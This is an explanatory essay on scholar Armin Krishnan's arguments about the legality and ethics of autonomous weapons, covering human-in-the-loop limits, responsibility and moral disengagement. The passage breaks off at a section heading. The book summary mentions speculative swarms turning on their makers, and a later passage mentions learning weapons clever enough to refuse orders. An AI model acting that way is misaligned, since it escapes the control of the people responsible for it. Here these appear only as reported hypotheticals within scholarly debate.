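# Armin Krishnan on the legality and ethics of autonomous weapons

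## Who is Armin Krishnan, and what does he count as an autonomous weapon?

Armin Krishnan (born 1975) is a German-born scholar of security studies who teaches at East Carolina University in the United States. Much of his work concerns how new technology and private business change the way states fight. He is best known for *Killer Robots: Legality and Ethicality of Autonomous Weapons* (2009), one of the first book-length studies of weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Krishnan holds that such weapons are not illegal in themselves and that the ethical objections to them are harder to answer. He expects a complete ban to fail, so he would limit their number and confine them to defensive roles.

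When he wrote the book, sophisticated autonomous weapons were mostly still to come. The US armed forces had 167 uncrewed aircraft in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010, according to *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer, 2010), a volume of interviews from the Austrian defence ministry. But when those aircraft were armed, a person normally fired the weapons remotely.

### From contractors to robots

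Krishnan came to autonomous weapons through his research on private military contractors. After a first degree in Munich, he moved to the University of Salford in England, where he wrote a master's dissertation on private military companies and then, in 2006, a doctorate titled *Military Privatization and the Revolution in Military Affairs*. (The "revolution" was the idea among strategists that information technology was transforming war.) He told Dabringer in 2010 that armed forces hired contractors mostly to maintain and operate complicated equipment, and seldom to fight. When he looked into that equipment, he noticed that automation was one of the biggest trends in the defence industry.

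Krishnan was sceptical at first, because robots seemed to offer little against guerrillas and terrorists, and because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had tried to build a robot army in the 1980s with little result. But he came to think that the military would be drawn to the new technology despite such doubts, and would find uses for it later. He was then left with the ethical question of what justifies killing enemies when one's own side puts nobody at risk. His article "Automating War: The Need for Regulation" appeared in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2009, and the book came out on 17 July that year.

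A month later he took up a visiting post at the University of Texas at El Paso, and in 2013 he moved to East Carolina University, where he directed the security studies programme from 2016 to 2025, as the university's *Dr. Armin Krishnan* records. Krishnan's curriculum vitae lists further work on the subject: a 2010 workshop paper on qualitative limits for armed uncrewed vehicles, a 2011 article on the same vehicles and arms control, and a 2013 essay on autonomous weapons and the future of war. He has also written books on targeted killing and military neuroscience.

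### The book and its neighbours

*Killer Robots* is about two hundred pages long, with an introduction, six chapters and a timeline. "The rise of military robots" goes back to German and Japanese experiments in the Second World War. In "Weapons autonomy and artificial intelligence", Krishnan asks how far machine intelligence might go and what problems very intelligent weapons could cause an army. "The robotics revolution of warfare" considers how war changes as humans command less of it. He argues for international rules in "The legality of autonomous weapons", and "Ethical considerations" also covers robots that take people's jobs and the idea of robot rights. The last chapter, "Dangerous futures and arms control", is the most speculative, with scenarios that include swarms that turn on their makers and wars between nanoscale machines.

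Krishnan attributes the move toward autonomous weapons to social causes as much as technical ones. He argues that modern societies have become less willing to accept the deaths of their own soldiers, so armed forces look for ways to fight with fewer people. Robots also don't need to be paid. Based on the scientists he read, he expected that machines could reach roughly human intelligence by 2030.

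The claim that Krishnan's book was "among the first" needs some qualification, because other books on military robots also came out in 2009. On 7 March, four months before his appeared, the *Financial Times* ran a review by Stephen Cave of three books on battlefield robots. The law blog Opinio Juris (2009) pointed readers to the review in *FT Review Essay on Battlefield Robots Books*. One of the three was *Wired for War* by the American defence analyst P. W. Singer (2009), who relied largely on interviews with robot scientists, drone pilots, generals, human rights campaigners, Iraqi insurgents and others. Presenting the book in New York that February, Singer mentioned finding four Pentagon research projects on armed autonomous systems, but he spent most of the talk on other subjects, such as militias' use of drones, the strain on pilots who kill by day and drive home for dinner, and a public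 that watches war as video clips.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* in the same year, drawing on research he had done since 2006 under a Defense Department contract. Park, in *Ronald C. Arkin*, summarises it as an attempt to show that engineers could build an "artificial conscience" into a military robot. Singer had written a broad survey in which autonomy was one theme of many, while Arkin had written a design proposal. Krishnan added a social scientist's treatment of autonomous weapons as a single problem of law, ethics and arms control, though others had already written about military robots and asked whether they could behave lawfully.

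Kanwar (2011), in *Post-human humanitarian law*, reviewed Krishnan's book together with Singer's, Arkin's and a legal treatise by William Boothby. In the abstract, Kanwar argues that the legal worry is "the gradual removal of humans" from the battlefield rather than the arrival of robots there. This thesis draws on all four works and is not a verdict on Krishnan. Wallach and Allen posted the abstract on their machine ethics blog in *Autonomy and Accountability in Robot Wars* (2010). Marten Zwanenburg also reviewed Krishnan's book, in *Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots* (2010).

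Another early reviewer credited Krishnan with a wide range of sources and plenty of history, and saw his uncertainty as the core of the book. Krishnan allows that limited use of autonomous weapons could make war less deadly, but also warns that they could destroy life on Earth. The reviewer's description seems fair, since Krishnan told Dabringer a year after publication that he had still not found the ultimate answer to the question that led him to write the book.

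### The terms of the argument

A teleoperated weapon is an uncrewed weapon that a person controls from a distance. Germany used one in the Second World War, a small tracked vehicle called the Goliath that carried explosives, but such weapons achieved little because the operator had to stay close and the enemy could easily cut the link. Satellite links and live video later let operators work from far away. In Krishnan's view, the Predator drone was no great technical breakthrough but became a military success because it let people apply human intelligence from a distance.

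States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but the US Department of Defense has had its own since November 2012, in Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The department kept this definition when it revised the directive in January 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

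It may not last. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no new text seems to have come out since. Analysts disagree about how much should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, picks targets and determines when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite.

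The distinction between teleoperated and autonomous weapons depends on how much a supervising person really does. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack. Krishnan finds the phrase imprecise. A crew for every machine is expensive, so armed forces want one operator to run many machines. As each operator takes on more of them, the machines act by themselves most of the time and the operator steps in only when something goes wrong. A government could then still claim that humans were in the loop when they were only supervising. Krishnan also asks how anyone would establish, after an attack, that a person had been in the loop. The US directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Liang observes that this phrase has never been clearly defined.

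The laws of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that govern how wars may be fought. The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. The separate rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, attacking a tank in empty desert poses little difficulty under either rule. If the tank is beside a block of flats, it is still a lawful target, but attacking it may be disproportionate.

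People are harder for a computer to identify as targets than tanks or aircraft. Krishnan pointed out in 2010 that computers already struggled to recognise a human shape, and that recognising whether the person was armed and posed a threat was much harder. Autonomous weapons could therefore be limited to attacking tanks and aircraft, but destroying those takes more firepower, which puts anyone nearby at greater risk.

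### Preset targets, rules and learning

Krishnan set out his own classification in a 2013 essay for E-International Relations, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*. He places weapons on a spectrum of autonomy according to how much of their surroundings they must interpret to carry out their missions.

The simplest weapons Krishnan counts as autonomous attack a predetermined, unique target. His example is the cruise missile, which he calls the oldest autonomous weapon. People choose its target and program its course. He says such weapons have raised no major ethical concern. He uses "autonomous" more broadly than the Pentagon, whose definition requires a weapon to select targets itself.

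Rule-based weapons select targets using conditions their designers set. They fire only at objects with certain features, in a certain area, under certain circumstances. An automated sentry gun is one example. South Korea had already introduced one, a stationary robot made by Samsung Techwin that could operate autonomously and controlled lethal weapons.

Krishnan thinks that designers can make a rule-based weapon conform to the laws of war, because they can write the legal limits into its rules and the machine cannot depart from them. But this rigidity also makes the weapon easy to evade, since it cannot adapt once an opponent has worked out what triggers it and avoids doing that. He gave Dabringer an example in 2010. A weapon that attacks only tanks and fighter jets might be lawful, but the fighters whom Western armies faced in Iraq and Afghanistan moved in civilian cars and trucks, and even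 on horses. If designers loosened the rules to include trucks, the weapon would be useful against these fighters but would also kill civilians.

It is unclear how much of the law designers can write down. Sarah Knuckey, commenting on Arkin's book alongside Park's summary, warns that legal rules are often highly contextual and subjective, and that lawyers have argued for years over the meaning of basic terms such as distinction. This is a problem for Krishnan too, though less than for Arkin. Krishnan's robot is lawful mostly because of where people put it and how little they let it shoot at. If those limits keep it away from doubtful cases, it does not have to judge them well.

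Krishnan uses the term "true autonomy" for self-learning machines. Their software improves its own performance by trial and error, or by genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the best. He names no existing weapon of this sort. Such a machine could adapt to an opponent who had studied it, which the sentry gun cannot do. But its behaviour would come from its experience rather than from a list that an engineer had checked, so it might develop in ways nobody foresaw, and a commander could not say in advance what it would attack. Krishnan doubts that any military would want a weapon so unpredictable, especially one that might be clever enough to refuse an order.

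Krishnan's scheme leaves out a common case: recognition software that engineers train on large amounts of data and then freeze before deployment. This software is not quite his self-learning machine, because it does not keep learning in the field. But nobody wrote its rules by hand either, and an engineer cannot simply tell by inspecting it what will trigger it. It can have some of the opacity he fears in learning machines and some of the rigidity he finds in rule-based ones.

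The simple end of the range also poses a difficulty. Krishnan expects advanced armed forces to rely on preset targets when they attack, and he imagines a tiny drone that searches for one particular person, confirms the identity by face recognition or DNA, and kills without harming bystanders. He groups this drone with the cruise missile. But a missile sent to a set of coordinates doesn't have to identify what is there, whereas the drone must determine whether the face in front of it belongs to the person on its list, and a false match kills a stranger. Although a human has chosen whom to kill, the drone has to identify that person, which looks much closer to selecting a target than Krishnan's category allows.

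### Defensive and offensive roles

Krishnan also classifies autonomous weapons by what they are for, and he bases his policy proposals on this distinction. He calls a weapon defensive if it guards a closed area, largely regardless of who started the war. His examples are the highly automated air and missile defences that armed forces have used since the early 1980s, smart mines, and other weapons that protect a fixed zone. These weapons can identify targets, trigger themselves and sometimes pursue the targets they find. They cannot go on the attack, because they lack mobility and endurance and recognise only a narrow set of targets. A person has to switch them on, reload them and repair them. They also tend to operate where there are few civilians, such as at closed borders, on the high seas or in outer space.

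An offensive weapon seeks out targets over a wide area. An autonomous one used in a populated area could misidentify people and so commit what would amount to war crimes. In 2013 Krishnan judged this role beyond the available technology. He also counts the teleoperated Predator as offensive, so the division between offensive and defensive weapons differs from the one between autonomous and teleoperated weapons. It does fit his classification by type of autonomy, since he considers rule-based weapons useful mainly for guarding an area.

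Krishnan's case for defensive autonomous weapons depends a good deal on the areas around them being empty. That is plausible for the deep sea but less so for land borders, which refugees and smugglers cross. Closing an area also doesn't protect the people who work inside it. Singer told the New York audience about an anti-aircraft cannon in South Africa that fired in a circle after what he called a "software glitch" and killed nine soldiers.

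Krishnan does not think the roles will stay separate by themselves. He foresees autonomous weapons progressing in stages, from responding to an intrusion to searching a large area and attacking first. He watches sentry robots most closely. Each year that one guards a border without a disaster adds to its record, and he told Dabringer that if the record is good enough, armies and police forces will be tempted to use such machines for attack or inside cities.

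## Are autonomous weapons already illegal?

Krishnan says they are not, because a weapon is illegal in itself only if nobody could ever use it lawfully. He told Dabringer in 2010 that to be banned on that ground, autonomous weapons would have to be "completely and inherently incapable" of complying with the customs of war. Otherwise lawyers have to examine each use. An army that sends a robot to kill civilians commits the same crime as one that sends a soldier with an assault rifle.

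### Judging the use instead of the weapon

Krishnan's test has a basis in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which opposes autonomous weapons, explains the treaty's relevant rule. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. A weapon that always had one of these faults would be unlawful everywhere.

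Krishnan accepts that the machines of 2010 could not generally distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, but he denies that this made every use of them unlawful. If a machine can reliably recognise a tank, he sees no legal problem in letting it attack an armoured column crossing uninhabited land, where there are no civilians to distinguish from soldiers. He thought such a column very unlikely in the wars of his day. Russian armour did advance into Ukraine in February 2022, but much of it used roads that ran through towns and villages.

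Krishnan also argues from history that states have long used mines that trigger themselves, and nobody regarded the use of automated weapons as a war crime in itself. Sea mines and anti-vehicle mines remain lawful, though he acknowledges that many states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. That campaigners needed a new treaty supports his argument, because it suggests that the older law had not already made those mines illegal. John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, and Dabringer explain that states treat the two kinds of land mine differently because an anti-personnel mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, while an anti-tank mine attacks an object. The precedent is therefore much weaker for machines that attack people than for those that attack vehicles and ships. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*,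 uses the same history to argue for regulation over a ban.

Krishnan then asks how accurate a machine would have to be. He considers it absurd to demand perfection, because many civilians died in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq through bad human decisions and legal but flawed conventional weapons. He is right that the law does not require an error-free weapon. But he offers no error rates for people or machines in similar conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular machine would be accurate enough. Software errors can also repeat in a way that human errors don't, because every copy of a weapon may make the same mistake.

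Krishnan's weakest evidence is that more than forty states were developing autonomous weapons, which he takes as a sign that they expected to resolve the legal problems. But states sometimes build weapons they know to be illegal, and Krishnan himself mentions that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty.

In principle, states should settle these questions before they field a weapon. Article 36 of the protocol requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This suits Krishnan's approach, because a reviewer could approve a machine for the deep sea and reject it for cities. But each state reviews its own weapons, and the process can go wrong. According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers reportedly decided that the armed Predator needed no review because the unarmed drone and the Hellfire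 missile had already passed separate reviews. Krishnan thought that a software upgrade could make a Predator autonomous without changing its appearance, and a reviewer who looked only at the parts would miss that change.

### Can a machine make the judgements that the law requires?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, gave Dabringer the opposing view in the same 2010 volume. Sharkey (2009) had already reported that plans were well under way for robots to locate and destroy targets without human intervention. In the interview, he argues that armed autonomous robots are against the spirit of the Geneva Conventions, because no machine has the sensing and reasoning needed to tell combatants from everyone else. Better cameras would not solve this, since the law does not define a civilian in a way a programmer could use. The 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant,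 and the older convention relies on common sense. The law also protects wounded soldiers and captives, so recognising a uniform would not be enough to establish whether a machine may shoot.

Proportionality is harder still. Sharkey says that there is no objective measure of it for a computer to calculate, and that the decision depends on a commander's experience and informed opinion. His example is a drone strike on a village that was meant to kill an al-Qaeda leader. Senior US officers reportedly knew that children were likely to die but thought the target valuable enough to justify the strike. Children did die, and DNA tests later showed that the leader had not been there. Sharkey asks whether the commander would have made the same calculation if told that American schoolchildren might be visiting the village.

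Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" to deal with both duties. As Human Rights Watch describes it, the software first checks whether the law or the rules of engagement forbid an attack, and whether orders require it. If the attack passes, the software estimates the military benefit and the likely civilian harm, and lets the weapon fire only if it rates the harm as acceptable. Sharkey replies that good rules are useless if the sensors supply the wrong information, and he thinks that a rule such as "if combatant then fire" may have an infinite number of exceptions. Arkin and Sharkey bet a pint of beer on whether the technology for telling combatants from civilians would be working within 25 years, by about 2035.

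Sharkey makes one claim about what machines can do now and another about what they could ever do. The first does little to weaken Krishnan's position, because he would say that many uses are unlawful for now. The second, that no machine could ever judge proportionality, would be a more serious problem for him if it were true. Even then, the weapons wouldn't be illegal in themselves if a person could judge proportionality beforehand.

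Hughes (2020) develops this answer in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University. Hughes agrees with Sharkey that machines will never be able to make the qualitative judgements that several rules require, but concludes that existing law is sufficient in most cases. People control an autonomous weapon in four "layers". Political leaders decide whether to fight with it, reviewers approve it for particular situations, developers decide how it recognises targets and civilians, and commanders decide how to use it in an attack. The law requires people in each layer to make the important decisions.

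This is a good reply for a short attack in a well-understood place. A commander can estimate the civilian harm from a ten-minute search of an empty stretch of sea, but not from a machine that will spend a week over a city, where the estimate may be wrong as soon as a bus turns into the street. Hughes's reasoning therefore supports roughly the weapons that Krishnan would allow, and offers little support for those that search for targets over wide areas.

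Legal scholars still disagreed about autonomous weapons in 2025. In 2023, Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics compare machines with an idealised human soldier, and several scholars published replies. Heller answered them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). In *Programmed to Obey*, Shereshevsky and Shany (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. They point out that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, and they want to preserve the human capacity to do more than the law requires. Sharkey gave an example of this capacity in 2010, describing troops who took off their helmets and let insurgents pass with a coffin, when a machine that fired might have broken no rule on targeting.

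The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of armed conflict, began asking states for new binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2021 and was still asking in 2025. It holds that existing law already limits the use of these weapons, but does not consider that law sufficient by itself. Its view of current law is closer to Krishnan's than to the view that every such weapon is already illegal.

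### Custom and the Martens Clause

Dabringer asked Krishnan whether customary law might fill the gap, and mentioned the Martens Clause, which appears in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and again in the 1977 protocol. Where treaties do not cover a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch reads this to mean that a weapon can be unlawful even if it violates no treaty or custom. Other lawyers read the clause more narrowly, as a reminder that states are not free to do whatever their treaties don't mention.

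In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology. But in the same opinion, the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Since the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely to settle whether sentry guns are legal.

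Krishnan's reply brought up nuclear weapons but did not discuss public conscience. He thinks nuclear weapons ought to count as illegal under customary law because they are indiscriminate and disproportionate. The nuclear powers keep them anyway, so he concludes that outlawing autonomous weapons would also be mainly a political decision. This may be a good prediction of how states will behave, but it is a poor argument about what the law says, since by the same reasoning no weapon that powerful states wanted to keep could be illegal.

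Krishnan did discuss one part of customary law, a supposed duty to keep a human in the loop. He attributed this view to David Isenberg, an American defence analyst, who wrote in *Asia Times* in August 2007 that the law of armed conflict forbids uncrewed systems to fire without an operator in the loop. Isenberg's text, which PaPaPeng (2007) reposted as *Robots in War* in an internet newsgroup, cites no treaty or judgment for this and does not mention custom. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell also argues that law and ethics both require humans to make lethal decisions close to the time of the killing.

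A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they believe the law obliges them to. State practice doesn't fit a rule requiring human approval for every attack. Canning found several weapons already in service that could attack without it. The Aegis system on US warships and the Patriot missile system have automatic modes, and the CAPTOR mine attacks submarines by itself but ignores surface ships. All of these weapons target objects rather than people. US Navy lawyers told Canning that they would require a person in the loop for an uncrewed system designed to target people. A custom that covered only attacks on people would therefore be easier to defend, although the view of one navy's lawyers is not enough to prove that it exists.

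### One operator and forty drones

Even if the law did require an operator, Krishnan doubts that the requirement would mean much once each operator had many machines to watch. Suppose, for example, that one person supervises 40 drones and each drone proposes a target every ten minutes. The operator would have to make a decision every 15 seconds, or 1,920 decisions in an eight-hour shift without a break. If each decision needed two minutes, the same person could supervise only five drones.

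In that time an operator could probably notice an obvious mistake, such as an ambulance in clear view. Checking who was in a house, or weighing their lives against the value of the target, would take much longer. In August 2012 a single operator with a laptop and a military radio commanded a swarm of aircraft in a US test. Human Rights Watch noted at the time that many experts thought it implausible for one person to oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft effectively, and warned that a swarm could in practice operate without human control.

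A disputed example comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the check was often only to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, the imaginary operator with 40 drones would have to catch 192 false targets in a shift.

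The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon on either account, because people ordered the strikes. The accounts differ on how much those people checked the targets, and outsiders have no records to settle the dispute. Krishnan raised this problem of proof in 2010.

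### Attacking the bow and sparing the archer

Canning's own proposal would avoid much of the difficulty by letting machines attack only weapons and equipment. A machine could target the "bow" or the "arrow" by itself, but only a person could decide to target the "archer". Canning's "dream machine" would take a soldier's rifle and saw it in half. A robot might also disable a ship's engine or put a hole through a tank's gun barrel, which would stop the enemy without necessarily killing the crew.

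Krishnan likes the aim of Canning's proposal. He agrees that attacking things is better than attacking people, and that autonomous weapons should control as little firepower as possible. He also told Dabringer that Canning "was not a hundred percent happy" with the account of the argument in *Killer Robots*, and promised to be more careful.

Krishnan's doubts are mostly practical. Soldiers still prefer bullets to non-lethal weapons, which may fail to stop an attacker. Giving these weapons to robots would help, since no soldier would die if the weapons failed, but the robots would then target people and would often pick civilians. Krishnan would accept this only if the weapons' effects were very mild. Canning also suggested a setting that would make the machine call a human operator whenever lethal force was needed. Krishnan was hopeful about this compromise but did not know whether it would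 work.

The legal difficulty depends on whether the targeted weapon carries its users or is carried by them. People inside a warship are usually its crew, and the law allows attacks on enemy crews. A rifle is much weaker evidence that the person holding it is a lawful target. In Isenberg's account of the proposal, a robot may destroy an insurgent's AK-47, and if the insurgent dies, that is "collateral damage". But a fighter is a lawful target anyway, so the label is unnecessary, and a shepherd carrying a rifle to guard his flock is a civilian whose death the attacker must take into account, whatever the robot was aiming at. The robot would still have to distinguish between them. Even attacking a tank can be unlawful, because its crew may be trying to surrender.

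### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing?

Krishnan divides legal responsibility between the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the company that builds it. Armed forces would write rules for its use, and the manufacturer would have to state the weapon's exact limitations. After a wrongful death, investigators would ask whether the commander had followed the rules and whether the weapon had worked as guaranteed. He treats moral responsibility as a separate and more complicated matter.

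The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in a 2007 article, also called "Killer Robots", that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. If the designers warned the buyer that the machine might choose wrong targets, it seems unfair to blame them when it does. They also cannot foresee everything a machine will do once it learns from experience. The commander sent the machine into battle but did not choose its targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it becomes to blame the commander. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Heyns (2017) makes the related legal argument that the right to life requires accountability.

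Krishnan's scheme works well when the commander or the manufacturer is at fault. A commander who sends a machine designed for the open sea into a harbour full of fishing boats has broken the rules, and a company whose sensor fails within its stated limits has broken its guarantee. The case is harder when both did what they should. Suppose a manufacturer promises 99 percent accuracy and delivers it, and commanders use the weapon only as the rules allow. It will still hit about ten wrong targets in 1,000 attacks, and anyone who asks Krishnan's two questions will find nobody at fault.

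Artillery shells can go astray just as robots can, and the law does not treat every civilian death as a crime. Sparrow's argument is therefore less persuasive against a predictable machine, whose errors a commander can weigh in advance as a gunner does. It is strongest against the self-learning weapons that Krishnan thinks no army would want. Krishnan's scheme also does not specify what the manufacturer would be responsible for. A company can pay damages for a faulty product, but the International Criminal Court can try only individuals, and a war crime normally requires intent or knowledge.

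Krishnan says that a government would be grossly negligent if it allowed anyone to deploy unpredictable machines, which moves the blame from the commander in the field to the officials who approved the weapon. Hughes finds existing law sufficient in most respects but proposes a modest addition so that the officials who review a weapon can be held responsible too.

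## What does Krishnan think is wrong with letting machines kill?

Krishnan thinks the hardest objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if every attack were lawful. He told Dabringer in 2010 that the ethical debate should be about fairness, not how well the machines recognise targets. This concern goes back to the question that led him to write the book: what justifies killing when one's own side risks nobody? He did not know whether such a war would be more humane than earlier ones or the "ultimate perversion" of war.

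### Killing without risk

If autonomous weapons destroyed an enemy battalion, killing 400 soldiers and no civilians while the attacker lost a few machines, the attack might be perfectly legal. Krishnan says that people would still be uncomfortable with such a one-sided massacre, and that any deadly attack by autonomous weapons could look like one "even if the target somehow deserved it".

This describes a feeling more than a reason. One possible reason comes from a traditional view of war, in which soldiers are allowed to kill each other because each is a danger to the other. A soldier who faces only machines might not be a danger to anyone.

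The American philosopher Bradley Strawser takes the opposite view. In "Moral Predators" (2010), he argues that a commander who gives someone a worthwhile task must not expose that person to more risk than the task requires. If a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander should send the drone. Strawser makes his support conditional in a *Guardian* article quoted in First Things' *Drone use is or at least can be moral* (2012), where he writes that drones can be morally preferable if they discriminate better than less precise weapons that put their operators at greater risk.

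Drone Wars UK's *Reflecting on the recent rash of writing on morality and drones* (2012) reports that Strawser admitted to a "gut feeling that there's something odd" about the "lopsided asymmetry" of drone killing. He did not think it made drones wrong, however. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that they continue a long history of moving soldiers away from their enemies. Archers and artillery crews have also killed people who could not hit back.

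Strawser relies on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who denies that soldiers on the two sides of a war are morally equal. On this view, if only one side has a just cause, it does not owe the other a fair fight. *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* replies that the older doctrine of equality is not so easy to overturn. In practice, nearly every government also believes its cause is just, so an aggressor could use the same argument to justify sending robots.

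Krishnan concedes much of this. He told Dabringer that the laws of armed conflict do not require fairness, that raising it may seem odd, and that leaders responsible for their soldiers' lives clearly don't want a fair fight. Risk can also make soldiers more dangerous to civilians. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, but a robot could wait to see whether the driver was armed. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, treat fairness as a question of how a weapon redistributes risk and conclude that some autonomous weapons would meet its requirements.

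Krishnan's objection is weak as a complaint about unequal odds. He himself says that fairness matters most to the soldiers who have to do the killing, and his better argument is about how killing without risk would affect them.

### Managers of violence

Krishnan calls autonomous weapons "devices rather than tools". A soldier uses a rifle, but only puts an autonomous weapon in place and leaves it to operate. He thinks this would turn soldiers into "managers of violence", who would find it hard to feel responsible for deaths they had not chosen. He fears they would become morally disengaged, no longer feeling guilty about the people killed. If guilt had been holding them back, more people would die. Krishnan considers this a moral problem even if all the dead were lawful targets.

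As part of his evidence, Krishnan said that Predator drone operators seemed to suffer more stress than jet pilots, because killing without risk is psychologically very hard for anyone but a psychopath. An army might therefore want to spare its operators by letting a reliable machine choose the targets. But their distress is also a sign that they still feel responsible, and handing the choice to a machine would remove that feeling along with the distress.

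Medical studies do not support the comparison with jet pilots. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the US Air Force health records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had higher raw rates of mental health problems, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, earlier problems and other factors. In a 2014 survey of about a thousand drone operators, the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 percent had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Pilots have a reason to hide such symptoms, because a diagnosis can ground them. Shift work and long hours also cause much of the strain, so even a high rate would not show that killing caused it.

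These results weaken Krishnan's factual claim but have little bearing on his fear about autonomy. Drone crews may watch a person for days before an attack and then see the result. Some of them suffer as combat pilots do, which suggests that distance alone does not make people indifferent. Soldiers who never chose or saw the victim might react differently. However, nobody has shown that they would kill more people, and armies have laid minefields and shelled unseen targets for generations.

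In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) accepts part of the argument, citing Krishnan's book for the point that these weapons make it easier for a commander to decide on an attack, though he does not think every death must be somebody's fault. Suppose engineers build a bridge over a river that has never been deeper than five metres in 200 years, and an eight-metre flood destroys it. People may die without anyone being to blame. But a commander, unlike the engineers, means to kill, and so has more to answer for even if the machine chooses the victims.

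### Can a robot have a conscience?

Ronald Arkin proposed building the missing restraint into the machine with his ethical governor. Krishnan replies that what engineers call a robot conscience is little more than a system of rules. However well the rules work, the robot feels neither compassion nor guilt. He mentions the argument that aircraft carrying nuclear weapons should keep human crews, because people will always be very reluctant to use such weapons, while a robot would run its program. A bomber crew might hold back even when the rules allow an attack, as the troops did in Sharkey's example when they let insurgents pass with a coffin.

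Sparrow makes a broader case against Arkin in *Robots and Respect*, a later article than "Killer Robots". He argues that a machine would have to understand intention, rights, legitimacy and justice to know whether a killing is murder, and that no list of rules captures why murder is so terrible. He also doubts that a robot could ask a human for help in difficult cases, because it would first have to recognise that a case was difficult. If we can't trust a machine to make moral judgements, he argues, we can't trust it to know when its judgements are unreliable.

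Arkin can answer that human emotions also lead soldiers to commit crimes, and that a robot would not take revenge for a dead friend. He has often cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Sparrow finds this evidence persuasive but thinks Arkin sets the standard too low, because a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by saying that others kill three.

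Krishnan's comparison is incomplete because he counts the mercy that an army would lose by replacing its human soldiers, but says little about the anger and fear it would also lose. Which loss matters more probably depends on the army and its orders.

### Respect for the enemy

Krishnan's argument is mostly about the people who kill, while Sparrow considers what the attacker owes to the people who die. Sparrow begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, anyone who intentionally does something to another person must treat them as a person. A soldier who decides that someone is a combatant, and not a civilian with a right to be spared, has at least considered that person, but if a machine makes the decision, it seems that nobody has.

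Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument. People could regard the robot as a tool and the officer who launches it as the one who kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates seldom knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those weapons are compatible with respect, autonomous weapons might be too.

Sparrow argues that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong because it expresses contempt. Surveys have found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and Sparrow concludes that sending one would also express contempt for the people it is meant to kill. He thinks this is enough to justify a ban, though he admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

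One of Krishnan's predictions further weakens Sparrow's argument about disrespect. Krishnan told Dabringer that societies would get used to autonomous weapons, much as they quickly got used to mobile phones and the internet. If public revulsion fades, Sparrow will lose most of his evidence of disrespect. Moral disengagement would still be a danger, and might become a greater one, because people who no longer found the weapons shocking would have less reason to hesitate.

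### Müller's case for the weapons

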